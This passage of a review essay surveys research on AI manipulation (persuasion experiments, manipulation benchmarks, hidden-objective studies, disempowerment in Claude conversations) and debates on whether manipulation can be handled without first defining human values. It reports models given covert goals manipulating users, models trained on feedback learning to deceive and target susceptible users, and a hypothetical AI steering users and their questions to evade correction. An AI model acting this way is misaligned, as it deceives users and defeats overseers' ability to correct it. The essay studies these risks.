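| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers gave the human debaters several advantages. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on which group of humans they talked to.

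When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, it lost its lead and only matched the coached debaters. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and began within a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The restriction also cut the AI's checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the different groups of persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%. Whether participants thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to how much the partner had got wrong.

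This measure detects any kind of influence, so a participant who moves 13 points because of good evidence counts the same as one who moves 13 points because of invented statistics. Researchers can tell the two apart by checking the claims, without taking a view on what the participant wants. For lies, then, separating manipulation from the question of what people want works well in practice.

Fact-checking works less well when manipulation relies on true claims. Alice's slanted briefing would pass any fact-check. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to work out what matters most, which is roughly what the briefing does to her. Testing for that requires knowing which claims matter to the person, which depends on what they care about.

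The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence. Donations are a more concrete measure than ratings on a screen, but they don't show whether anyone was wronged, because the data would be the same for a participant who had long meant to give more to charity and one who regretted the gift an hour later.

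### Counting manipulative tactics

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tried to measure manipulation itself. They define it as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, and they distinguish process harm from outcome harm. On their account, every attempt at manipulation does process harm, because it fails to respect the person's ability to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person's self-interest.

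This division bears closely on whether the two problems are separate by definition. If process harm can be measured on its own, measuring it doesn't require knowing what the person wants.

The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, personal finance and health. Some participants read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to put more money into a risky fund. The researchers instructed it to use manipulative tactics in one version, and not to deceive or invent misinformation in the other. They recorded changes in participants' beliefs, then offered them a chance to act on those beliefs, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their pay for a trial of a food supplement. The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the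 charities.

An AI judge measured the process by searching the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one of them in 30.3% of the model's responses when the model was instructed to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when it wasn't.

Using three times as many tactics did not reliably produce more change. On public policy, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did, but did not differ significantly from each other. On finance, the version told to manipulate was better at strengthening beliefs that people already held, but no better at reversing beliefs or getting people to stake money. On health, it reversed more beliefs. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change and disparaging other groups with more, but these results are only suggestive because the researchers tested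 many correlations without correcting for the number of tests.

Measuring manipulation still requires a judgement about people's interests. For the process measure, the team made that judgement when they consulted experts and chose eight tactics to count. Appealing to fear is one of them, so an assistant that openly asks Alice to picture an empty chair at her daughter's wedding would score as manipulative, even if the facts justified her fear. The slanted briefing would score zero because it uses none of the eight. The researchers left the judgement out of the outcome measure. They could not ethically harm anyone, so they counted any movement towards the model's goal, and they call the result "persuasive efficacy" because honest persuasion may have caused some of it.

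*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for comparing models without human participants. It tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, in which each model had a private instruction setting its main objective. GPT-4o played the user for four turns and also judged each conversation, scoring it from 0 to 10 on 15 tactics, including flattery, false urgency and emotional blackmail.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average manipulation scores above 30 out of 150, significantly higher than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 scored lower than these four despite having the second-highest rating for general ability, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative. The models never flatly denied facts in 13,000 conversations. They relied more on flattering feedback, concealed intentions and feigned weakness.

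The judge also rated how well the simulated user kept its own judgement, and this rating fell as the manipulation score rose, with a correlation of −0.89. The same model played the user and marked the result, so the correlation may mostly reflect GPT-4o's consistent idea of how a manipulated person behaves. It therefore may not contradict the DeepMind studies, where more tactics did not reliably mean more effect. The manipulation score also combines tactics with opposite effects, since emotional blackmail went with much less resistance and feigned weakness with slightly more. As a check, 14 trained people scored 1,680 of the samples. The benchmark is a reasonable way to compare how models act under the same instructions, but it contains no evidence about how they affect people.

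### Hidden incentives

Another way to detect manipulation is to look for a concealed aim. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) first ask whether an influence is manipulative, based on how hidden it is, what weaknesses it exploits and how closely it is tailored to the person, and then whether it is wrong. They therefore allow that manipulation can be benign, whereas Akbulut and colleagues treat all manipulation as harmful. Two research groups can report different amounts of manipulation in the same conversation because they define the word differently.

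Shen and colleagues recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations the model had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the person depend on AI or buy something. In others it had a hidden prosocial aim or no hidden aim. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A lonely participant, for instance, rated the claim that AI can provide emotional support.

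Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting moves in either direction. The researchers ran several existing manipulation detectors over the conversations. Scores for deceptive, unethical or manipulative language had essentially no relationship to how far a participant had moved. A general persuasiveness score was slightly more predictive, with a correlation of 0.14.

When the researchers asked four language models to predict the change directly, the correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.46. But the predictions still missed by 14 to 17 points on average, and predicting no change for anybody would have missed by about 16. A developer could not yet use such a model to tell which users an assistant is affecting.

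Looking for hidden aims has an advantage over counting tactics, because whether an aim is hidden is a fact about the assistant and can be established without consulting the user's values. Labelling the aim "harmful" or "prosocial" does require a judgment about values. Most people would call it harmful for an assistant to quietly try to make a lonely person dependent on it. They might not agree about another aim labelled harmful, putting productivity ahead of well-being. Someone who cares more about their work than their comfort might consider that good advice. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that a nudge can be good for society and still be paternalistic towards the person.

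In a follow-up, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can protect themselves from manipulation once they know about it. The study had 488 people seek advice from an assistant with a harmful hidden objective. For some participants, a new interface flagged manipulative tactics as they occurred, explained them and named the incentive they might serve. People who saw these disclosures moved 78% less towards the assistant's objective than people who didn't. They also rated the assistant as less ethical and less reliable.

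This is the best experimental evidence that useful work on manipulation can come before anyone has worked out what people want. The interface works without information about a user's values because it leaves the user to decide what to do about the warning. However, every assistant in the experiment had a harmful objective, so the result doesn't show whether the same warnings would also put people off good advice, a risk that Smith and colleagues mention. The researchers also knew the assistant's objective because they had set it, whereas Alice's assistant learned to soothe her in training, and its developers may not have known of any incentive to disclose.

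### Handing over one's own judgement

In experiments like these, researchers introduce the manipulation on purpose. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for something similar in ordinary use. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when the paper came out, and the study covers 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Language models read and classified the conversations so that no researcher saw users' messages.

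The researchers say an interaction disempowers a person to the extent that it makes the person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less true to their own values, or their actions less in line with those values. This is the only one of these studies whose definition mentions values directly. The definition is hard to apply for the reason described earlier, that a transcript rarely shows what someone's authentic values are, so they mostly measured the potential for distortion, meaning conversations in which it could easily occur.

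For value judgements, the scale measures how far a person lets the AI decide moral questions. At the lowest level, Claude helps people clarify their own values. At the highest, people systematically let Claude decide, and may tell it that they trust only its ethical guidance. In the 7,883 conversations that the classifier rated moderate or severe, Claude most often judged people in the user's life, calling partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling users to leave them. Users had nearly always asked for a verdict, and they seldom disputed it.

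Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. Moderate and severe cases together were far more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%. These figures are best read as rough estimates, because the classifier was within one level of human raters more than 95% of the time, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

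Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user who came back and wrote "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but they warn against reading this as good news, because their method works only if people notice the distortion and mention it in the same conversation.

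Alice would not appear in these figures. She is content and endorses what the assistant did, and no single conversation would show a year of soothing. A method that relies on regret detects people who still hold enough of their original standards to object, but misses those whose standards the assistant has changed. To detect cases like hers, the researchers would need to know what Alice's values were apart from the assistant's influence, which is the problem they had set aside by measuring potential.

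Their framework also includes a view about which changes to people's values are legitimate. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering them, however good its intentions. They accept that deferring to someone else can be harmless. But someone who carefully decided to rely on Claude's moral advice could write much the same messages as someone who drifted into relying on it.

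### What users reward

Sharma and colleagues examined over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations with signs that the user had adopted false beliefs. In this separate dataset, the classifier did flag some conversations as having led to distorted value judgements or actions, and users rated those well below average. These low ratings are only limited reassurance, because the signs the classifier looked for included regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up.

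The share of flagged conversations in the feedback data rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, users may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Developers who train a model on such ratings reward whatever behaviour produced them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, and the models learned to deceive and manipulate where that worked. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else acceptably, so a developer who checked average behaviour would have seen very little wrong. Adding ordinary safety training, or using another model to screen the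 training data, helped in some cases but produced subtler manipulation in others.

A milder case occurred outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users excessively. The company later said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened its existing safeguards against flattery.

Sharma and colleagues tested a different part of the process, the preference model that developers often train to imitate people's judgements and then use to score replies as the reward. The researchers wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had a standard preference model choose among them. Choosing more selectively by its scores barely changed how common disempowering replies were. This model had been trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness,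 which may explain why it did not favour such replies even though users seemed to, but it gave a developer no protection against them either. Neither this test nor the GPT-4o episode shows a deployed assistant singling out susceptible users, as the simulated assistants did.

The ratings matter to whether the two problems are separate because they look like evidence of what people want. A developer could count a thumbs-up as approval, as the final-reward rule does, and conclude that users want an assistant that confirms their suspicions. To discount those ratings, the developer needs a reason to think the conversation distorted users' judgement.

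### How little is known about lasting change

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what people believed or did within minutes of a conversation. Shen and colleagues measured beliefs once, immediately afterwards, and say they don't know whether the changes lasted. Akbulut and colleagues also measured outcomes in the same session as the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues did follow up with their participants. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 of them rated the same policies again. Among these people, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, the AI had changed what participants chose on one occasion without measurably changing how generous they were. When they received a new £1 about four and a half months later,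 those who had talked to the AI gave no detectably larger share of it than the others.

The 1.9 points that persisted are still only a change of opinion about a policy. None of these studies tested whether an AI had changed people's own preferences or the standards by which they judge policies, so there is almost no direct evidence about the kind of change Alice underwent. The decay is mildly encouraging, but her assistant talked to her for a year, and Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations as an open question.

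That gap will be hard to fill. People's moral judgements drift on their own, as the kidney-allocation study found, so researchers would also have to follow similar people who didn't use the assistant. An experiment designed to damage people's values over several months would be unethical, and Smith and colleagues deliberately chose effects that would not do long-term harm. Researchers can instead observe people who already use assistants heavily, but then they have to separate the assistant's influence from whatever led those people to use it so much. If they did find a lasting change, they would still have to decide whether it was legitimate.

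### Laws and company rules

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess.

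AI companies also have their own rules. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capability thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework, which covers severe risks. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion in its equivalent framework that April, leaving it to its other policies. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution and the December 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec set out how the companies' models should behave in conversation.

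| Rule | What it covers | Where a judgement about people's interests enters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Techniques that impair informed decisions | Which harms are significant |
| EU code of practice | Strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or important decision-makers | Which distortions endanger democracy or basic rights |
| Google DeepMind's threshold | A model's ability to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings | Whether severe harm would be likely to follow |
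| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering users to serve an agenda of the model's own | Which facts and viewpoints are relevant |
| Anthropic's constitution | Influence that exploits psychological weaknesses or biases | Which emotional appeals are relevant, and what reliance a person would endorse on reflection |

The first three depend mainly on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues criticise relying on outcomes in tests before release, when developers can observe what a model does but not what will happen to its users. They want testers to count manipulative attempts too, including those that fail. A developer applying Google DeepMind's threshold can partly rely on experiments like theirs, since measuring how much a model influences people requires no view about what those people should think or do. The developer does need such a view to decide whether the influence would be harmful.

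The AI Act bases that judgement on interests that almost everyone has. Its recitals, which explain the articles, mention harm to physical and psychological health and to finances. If soothing made Alice seriously ill, a court could call the harm significant without deciding whether she cares more about health or comfort. It would still have to decide whether the assistant's technique was manipulative and what she would have done without it. Courts are used to settling such questions from evidence.

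This is a practical way to separate the two problems, but the less an influence affects those common interests, the less protection the article offers. The lie about closed restaurants is plainly deceptive, but one burger is not a significant harm. An assistant that turned Bob into a contented believer in conspiracy theories might not harm his health or savings. The code of practice could cover a model that did this to millions of people, because it focuses on large populations, but it was not written to protect a single person like Bob.

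The two company documents on conversation apply to small cases as well as large ones because they describe methods of influence. Both rule out the lie about the restaurants. Anthropic's constitution allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, so it would probably permit the empty chair if the operation improved Alice's chances of being at the wedding. OpenAI's Model Spec treats selective emphasis as a form of steering, so it covers the briefing if the assistant slants it to serve an agenda. Applying either document, like applying the philosophers' accounts of trickery, requires some idea of what is relevant to the person's decision.

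Soothing is harder for both, because the assistant need not lie and it isn't obvious that a system trained to keep Alice satisfied has an agenda apart from hers. Anthropic's constitution comes closest to covering this, since it accepts a person's reliance on Claude only where they would endorse it on reflection. That is a rule about manipulation stated in terms of idealised values. To follow it, an assistant would have to predict what Alice would think of her year of soothing if she considered it carefully, and it would need to know whether to use her views as they were in September or in January.

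## Which problem to work on first

AI safety has more open problems than researchers, so a disagreement about how manipulation relates to human values is partly about what to work on next. Paul Christiano, who later co-wrote *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave an influential answer in 2018 when he defined an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants.

An AI can be aligned in this sense and still get things wrong. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it believes someone likes them, but the person prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it is trying to please the person. Its mistake is a failure of competence, as is any other failure to understand people well.

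Under this definition, many failures count as incompetence rather than misalignment. Alice's soothing assistant is misaligned if it pursues high satisfaction scores for their own sake. If it sincerely but wrongly believes that she wants to be soothed, it is aligned but incompetent, even though she spends the year eating fast food in both cases.

Wei Dai, who has written about AI risk for many years, objected that the definition moved two urgent problems out of "alignment": helping people understand their own values, and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs. He preferred a broader definition, which he attributed to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), under which alignment covers whatever it takes for advanced AI to turn out well. He worried that people who heard that alignment was the urgent problem would conclude that everything else could wait.

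Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle priorities, and he regretted having written that the broader usage included much less urgent problems. But he thought that usage was too broad, since it seemed to cover even making an AI better at predicting the world. He wanted to discuss the problems separately and compare their importance openly.

Another participant defended putting motives first, arguing that a well-motivated AI would easily realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they did. Dai replied that realising this is easy but helping is much harder. He added that an AI can't tell which actions are high-impact without some idea of what matters. To someone who cares only about preventing suffering, any money not spent on stopping humanity from settling space might be an irreversible loss. An AI that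 took many such views seriously would find almost nothing safe to do.

### Letting people decide how their values change

Christiano usually reframed Dai's concern as one about people's preferences. He said that society's values will change, that people have preferences about how they change, and that an AI could follow those preferences as it follows any others. For example, Alice might welcome changes that come from talking to her doctor but reject changes that come from advertising.

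Dai answered by comparing values to mathematicians' beliefs, which will also change. Few mathematicians would say they simply have preferences about how their beliefs change. They want true beliefs, and their preferences about method are guesses about how to get them. If there are moral truths, people's preferences about how their values should develop may be mistaken in the same way. An AI that just followed those preferences would miss the chance to help people find out what they ought to value. Dai thought nobody could yet rule out moral truths, though he didn't claim to know they exist. He also thought Christiano's framing made the problem seem easier and less serious than it might be.

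Christiano didn't think the framing made the problem easier. People can be wrong about their own preferences. For example, someone might tell a robot to do something they would object to if they understood the consequences. And someone who believes in moral truth can prefer that their values converge on it.

Dai then imagined a user who wants to discover their true values by some method and asks an AI to help. If there are no moral truths, the AI only needs to check that the user really wants to use that method. If there are moral truths, it should also consider whether the method is likely to work, and perhaps warn the user or refuse to help. Christiano said that by "want" he had always meant what the user would want in some idealised sense. An AI serving those idealised wants would give much the same warning.

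This reply answers the objection but makes the proposal less useful as a shortcut. If "preferences about how values change" means whatever Alice says today, an assistant can follow them and still help her make a mistake. If it means her idealised preferences, developers need an account of idealised values before the assistant can apply the rule. Christiano accepted that defining "what the person wants" is part of the alignment problem. His proposal therefore fits the view that the problem of manipulation is part of the problem of determining values.

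### Comparing the risks

Christiano said his reasons for putting motives first were entirely quantitative. He thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that AI would be clearly superhuman within 20 "subjective" years, a measure that allows for AI speeding events up. He guessed that in that case misaligned motives would destroy about 20% of the value of the future. Multiplying one-third by 20% and dividing by 20 years gives an expected loss of about 0.3% a year. He thought work on how society's values change might be a tenth as cost-effective as work on motives.

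Dai thought that well-motivated AI corrupting people's values was about as dangerous as badly motivated AI, and he put each risk above 20% if superhuman AI arrived within that period. He didn't know how to support these figures with a calculation, so he offered an argument that didn't depend on them. As far as he knew, about 20 people were working full-time on AI motives and nobody was working on the corruption of values. Even if corruption were only a tenth as large a risk, he argued, it should have about a tenth as many people, or two. Christiano agreed that ten to one was about right.

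They therefore disagreed widely about the size of the danger, but much less about whether someone should start working on it. The staffing figures are now out of date. Anthropic's studies of disempowerment and Google DeepMind's studies of harmful manipulation are at least close to the research that Dai found missing.

Christiano gave two main reasons for his lower estimate. The first was that people who care about keeping their values intact already have a rough idea of how to do it, provided their AI systems are aligned. In the extreme case, a person could live apart from the world, reflect at their own pace, and take control of their resources when they were ready. The AI would compete and trade on their behalf, so competition would put no pressure on their values. Someone would still have to choose the conditions under which the person reflects, as with idealised reflection.

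His second reason was that most people don't care much about how their preferences change, so better knowledge of how to protect those preferences would go largely unused. Dai replied that if users don't care, the designers of AI systems have more influence over how users' values develop, so it is more important that designers know how to use that influence well. He also thought it would be easier to persuade a few designers to build in protection than to persuade every user to ask for it. This reply is convincing for products with default settings, which most people never change. But it depends on designers wanting to protect users even when users reward an assistant for flattering them.

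Which problem to work on first depends on how soon each needs solving, as well as on its size. Christiano thought people could easily postpone working out how to deliberate about their values, since they don't need the answer until they start deliberating. Helping them avoid errors along the way might be more urgent. He also accepted that AI might speed up changes in values without speeding up the understanding needed to guide them, which would leave less time for useful work. If an AI has already changed the people who were going to deliberate, they can't simply resume where they left off. This is a reason to work on manipulation first, even for someone who thinks its definition depends on values.

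### Corruption by well-meaning AI

Dai described two neglected problems, and he drafted his account of the first during his exchange with Christiano. It starts from a well-known weakness of machine learning, which is that a system that performs well on familiar inputs may fail on unfamiliar ones. People can also construct inputs that make it fail, called adversarial examples, such as a slightly altered photograph that it labels as something absurd. Dai saw no reason to expect human value judgements to be more reliable. He suspected that people judge sensibly only within a small range of situations.

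Even an aligned AI might lead people out of that range. It could give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or invent pleasures that some part of them can't resist, like stronger versions of video games and social media. It might also produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive, either because someone asked for them or while sincerely trying to help.

The search for people's values can be dangerous too. An AI that tries thousands of proposals on Alice to find the one she likes best may find one that exploits a flaw in her judgement. The more thoroughly it searches, the more likely this becomes. Developers who put value learning first, and expect it to prevent manipulation as well, could therefore make such exploitation more common.

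A commenter asked what it would mean for a value system to fail in this way. A classifier that calls a cat a lorry is wrong because there is a right answer, but people's values seem to be the standard of what is right for them. Another participant had already described the failure as behaving badly by the standards of people's "endorsed idealizations". That gives the problem a clear meaning but makes it depend on idealised values. On this account, unintended corruption isn't defined independently of working out what people want.

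Others doubted that human judgement is so fragile, because people can reason explicitly as well as react, and they often notice when an argument feels wrong. They added that explicit reasoning has worked well in modern environments very different from the one it evolved in. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both may err in the same direction, as when people reason their way to what they already want to believe. He cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where people have defeated this check without AI, and he expected a capable AI to do so more easily.

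One participant thought that researchers who improve safety alongside capability could leave this problem to the future. That is reasonable if no generation of systems damages the judgement people need to deal with the next. Dai thought that these researchers should at least acknowledge that someone would have to solve the problem later.

### Attack and defence

Dai's second neglected problem is deliberate manipulation by AI systems that serve somebody else, or nobody. If many people and companies have capable AI systems, they each have an incentive to use them to change other people's values to their own advantage, even when the victims lose more than the manipulators gain. However carefully Alice's own assistant is designed, the burger chain can still use a different one to manipulate her.

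He thought the attacker had the easier task. Someone training an AI to change people's values can check whether the target now accepts the new values or has started behaving as the attacker wants, so each attempt produces a clear score the AI can learn from. Someone training an AI to protect people needs examples labelled as manipulation or useful discussion, and it isn't clear how to label them. Alice could protect herself by cutting off all contact, even with her friends, since an attacker might be using them to influence her. But she would then lose the conversations through which people normally improve their values.

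An imperfect defence against manipulation can block many more honest messages than manipulative ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of the next 1,000 messages to Alice are manipulative, and that her assistant blocks 90% of these but also 10% of the honest ones. It blocks 9 manipulative messages and 99 honest ones, and one manipulative message still reaches her.

The persuasion experiments support part of Dai's argument. Changes of opinion are easy to measure, and AI systems already produce larger ones than expert humans do, but most of the change fades within months. An attacker who wants a vote or a purchase learns immediately whether the attempt worked, while one who wants to change Alice's values permanently may have to wait months for each result. Training an AI to manipulate people is therefore easiest when the change doesn't need to last.

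Defenders can measure some of their successes too, as in the experiment that warned people about an assistant's hidden objective. Developers could train protective systems on many such staged attacks. The systems would learn to recognise attackers with known aims, but not which honest attempts to change someone's mind they should let through.

Two commenters on a later post by Armstrong debated what a protective assistant could do if a friend sent its user a philosophical argument that an AI had designed to be persuasive. One suggested that the assistant could warn that the argument looked one-sided and point to equally persuasive counterarguments. It might also tell the user that a different argument could have convinced them of the opposite, and ask whether they still wanted to read this one. The other replied that nearly any argument has persuasive counterarguments, so the assistant would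 always give this warning, and that its own counterarguments might be just as misleading. Friends might also stop sending arguments if they feared that the assistant would talk the user into the opposite view.

Dai identified another disadvantage for defenders. An AI whose owner wants something simple, such as more burger sales, has a clear goal. Alice's values are complicated and partly undecided, so her assistant has to protect them while leaving her free to develop them. A commenter thought preventing such a contest was more important, and Dai agreed that AI systems might avoid one by cooperating or even merging. But he expected the terms of any merger to reflect each side's bargaining power, which would again favour owners with simple values.

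Working out what humans value would help Alice's assistant somewhat. The assistant could recognise messages that push her towards things she would reject on reflection, and she would have fewer doubts for an attacker to exploit. One commenter gave the example of a threat to torture a huge number of simulated people. Someone unsure how to weigh preventing suffering against creating happiness may give in, but if they knew that happiness can outweigh suffering, they may see that they could do more good with the resources the attacker is demanding.

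However, the burger chain would still have a reason to manipulate Alice, and its AI might still be more capable than hers. If the chain obtained the same account of her values, it would also know which appeals were most likely to work. So deliberate manipulation by others needs a different solution from the problem of determining values. Laws, secure communications and limits on who may target whom could reduce it without a better theory of what people want.

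### Why similar values might make manipulation minor

Armstrong argued in 2019 that manipulation can't be cleanly defined, but he also thought that the closer an AI's values are to people's, the less it needs to manipulate them and the milder its manipulation will be. An assistant that wants what Alice wants can usually just help her get it. He thought that similar values, combined with bans on certain practices and perhaps physical limits on what the AI can do, might make serious manipulation very unlikely.

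This is a good argument about an AI that manipulates people to get its own way. It doesn't cover Dai's first problem, in which an AI with good motives corrupts people's values by accident, or his second, in which the manipulating AI belongs to someone else. It also barely addresses how closely the AI's values must match a person's to prevent manipulation. If the assistant gives slightly more weight to health than Alice does, and one frightening story would change her diet for decades, that small difference could give it a reason to tell her the story.

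### Armstrong's case for starting with human values

In 2021, Armstrong compared two research plans. In the first, researchers find out how to make a powerful AI do anything at all safely, then point it at human values. In the second, which he favoured, they aim at human values from the start.

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* argues for starting with an AI that performs tasks of limited scope, such as painting all the cars on Earth pink, within a limited time and with limited effort. If users choose a sufficiently valuable task, finding a safe way to do it might be simpler than identifying everything people value. Armstrong borrows a similarly limited task from Yudkowsky, which tests whether a powerful AI can copy a strawberry without doing anything terrible in the process.

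Armstrong agreed that an AI that could pass this test would, in most cases, be aligned. But he thought it would already need to know a lot about human values. A powerful AI can't avoid affecting the world, so it has to decide which effects count as large or dangerous. Suppose it finds that its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, and that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace far less mass, but people care enormously about that and hardly at all about the orbits. After the strawberry is finished, the AI also has to decide whether anyone may use the machines it built, and if so, who.

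One commenter accepted that danger depends on human values but thought this a weak conclusion, since any superintelligent AI would have learned a lot about those values anyway. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already had. The commenter said an AI need only behave like a well-motivated personal assistant, which requires some knowledge of values but not a position on exotic philosophical cases.

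Armstrong asked what such an AI should do if its actions would determine which of two new AI designs people deployed, and both would take the world into unfamiliar territory. The commenter would have the AI explain the options truthfully and ask people which they preferred. If the answer depended on the order of the questions, the AI could ask people how they wanted to be asked. If that didn't help, it could choose at random or take an average. In general, the commenter expected failures caused by an AI not knowing all human values to be unlikely, avoidable by deferring to people, or not very important.

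Deferring works well when people have settled views or are choosing between acceptable options. If Alice's answer about two restaurants depends on which one the assistant mentions first, the assistant can toss a coin. Deferring works less well when an AI has already influenced the people it defers to. If the assistant had soothed Alice, her answer would be clear and wouldn't depend on the order of the questions, so nothing in the procedure would prompt the assistant to question it. The procedure relies on something else having protected her judgement.

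Another commenter compared how much work the two plans would take. The commenter argued that an AI could learn what most people consider uncontroversial by watching enough videos, and developers could motivate it to stay within those limits. More complicated norms would require more videos, but no more work on the AI's motives. The AI could make tea, and do nothing when it faced a real moral dilemma. Armstrong replied that an AI able to judge which trade-offs are acceptable while making tea would already know so much about human preferences that very little work would remain. The commenter thought a lot would remain, because one person's quirks and borderline cases are much harder to capture than common norms.

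These norms would rule out the lie about closed restaurants. They give less guidance on soothing, since comforting an anxious person is usually uncontroversial. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much of the danger comes from influence that looks normal at every step.

The commenter who recommended deferring work on AI persuasion saw it as a different kind of failure, in which the AI knows what people would want but harm still follows. They guessed, using figures they called "very fake", that work on AI motives was about 100 times more valuable than work on persuasion. They accepted that if badly motivated AI posed a 10% risk of existential catastrophe, they would put the risk from persuasion at about 0.1%. Their critic thought the risk from motives was at most five times as large as the risk from persuasion. Such a wide disagreement between two informed people suggests that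 nobody should rely heavily on either figure.

### Whether a correctable AI would be good enough

The same questions came up again in May 2026, in the comments on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. One commenter agreed with Byrnes that no sharp line separates manipulation from help, but thought people could draw the line well enough by judgement. They could tell a corrigible AI not to influence them in ways they would consider manipulative, and to report any borderline cases. The commenter thought this would lead to a future people liked very much, though it might not be the one they would most want.

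Another commenter objected, using the first commenter's example of an AI that also has a mild desire for a world full of pretty pink ponies. The AI never speaks to people in a way they would call manipulative, but among the remaining ways of speaking, it picks whichever leads to the most ponies. The objector expected that an outside observer would see severe manipulation, even if the person in the conversation never noticed anything wrong.

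A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the AI can word each answer in 1,000 ways that Alice would accept, and that the wordings' effects on her liking for ponies are normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 point on a 100-point scale. If the AI picks wordings at random, 20 answers will typically move her 4 or 5 points in either direction. If it always picks the wording that most increases her liking, each answer will move her about 3.2 points, and 20 answers about 65 points. The calculation assumes that the effects last and add up, which the persuasion studies give some reason to doubt.

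The first commenter replied that an honest AI would admit what it was doing if asked. It might say it planned to keep emphasising how wonderful ponies are, and the person could then tell it to stop. Someone who didn't object and came to want the ponies would probably be content with that future. The objector would instead switch the AI off, but worried that it could steer people away from asking the question or arrange for someone less careful to ask it. The AI could also commit in advance to behaving in a way that made the honest answer sound less alarming.

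The two commenters were imagining different AIs. The objector's AI pursues ponies and treats the rule against manipulation as an obstacle to work around. The first commenter's AI wants to follow instructions more than it wants ponies, so it uses all its intelligence to avoid manipulating people. If developers can build the second AI, the pony problem is much smaller. But the objector doubted that current training would make following instructions an AI's strongest desire, and thought the equivalent of ponies in real systems would be a desire for positive feedback from people.

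An AI could change what the user counts as manipulation, which is a weakness of both the "good enough" approach and definitions based on meta-preferences. People could reduce this risk by writing down their standards early and having someone who doesn't use the assistant review the borderline cases. Neither step requires a full account of anyone's values, so the "good enough" approach supports starting practical work on manipulation now.

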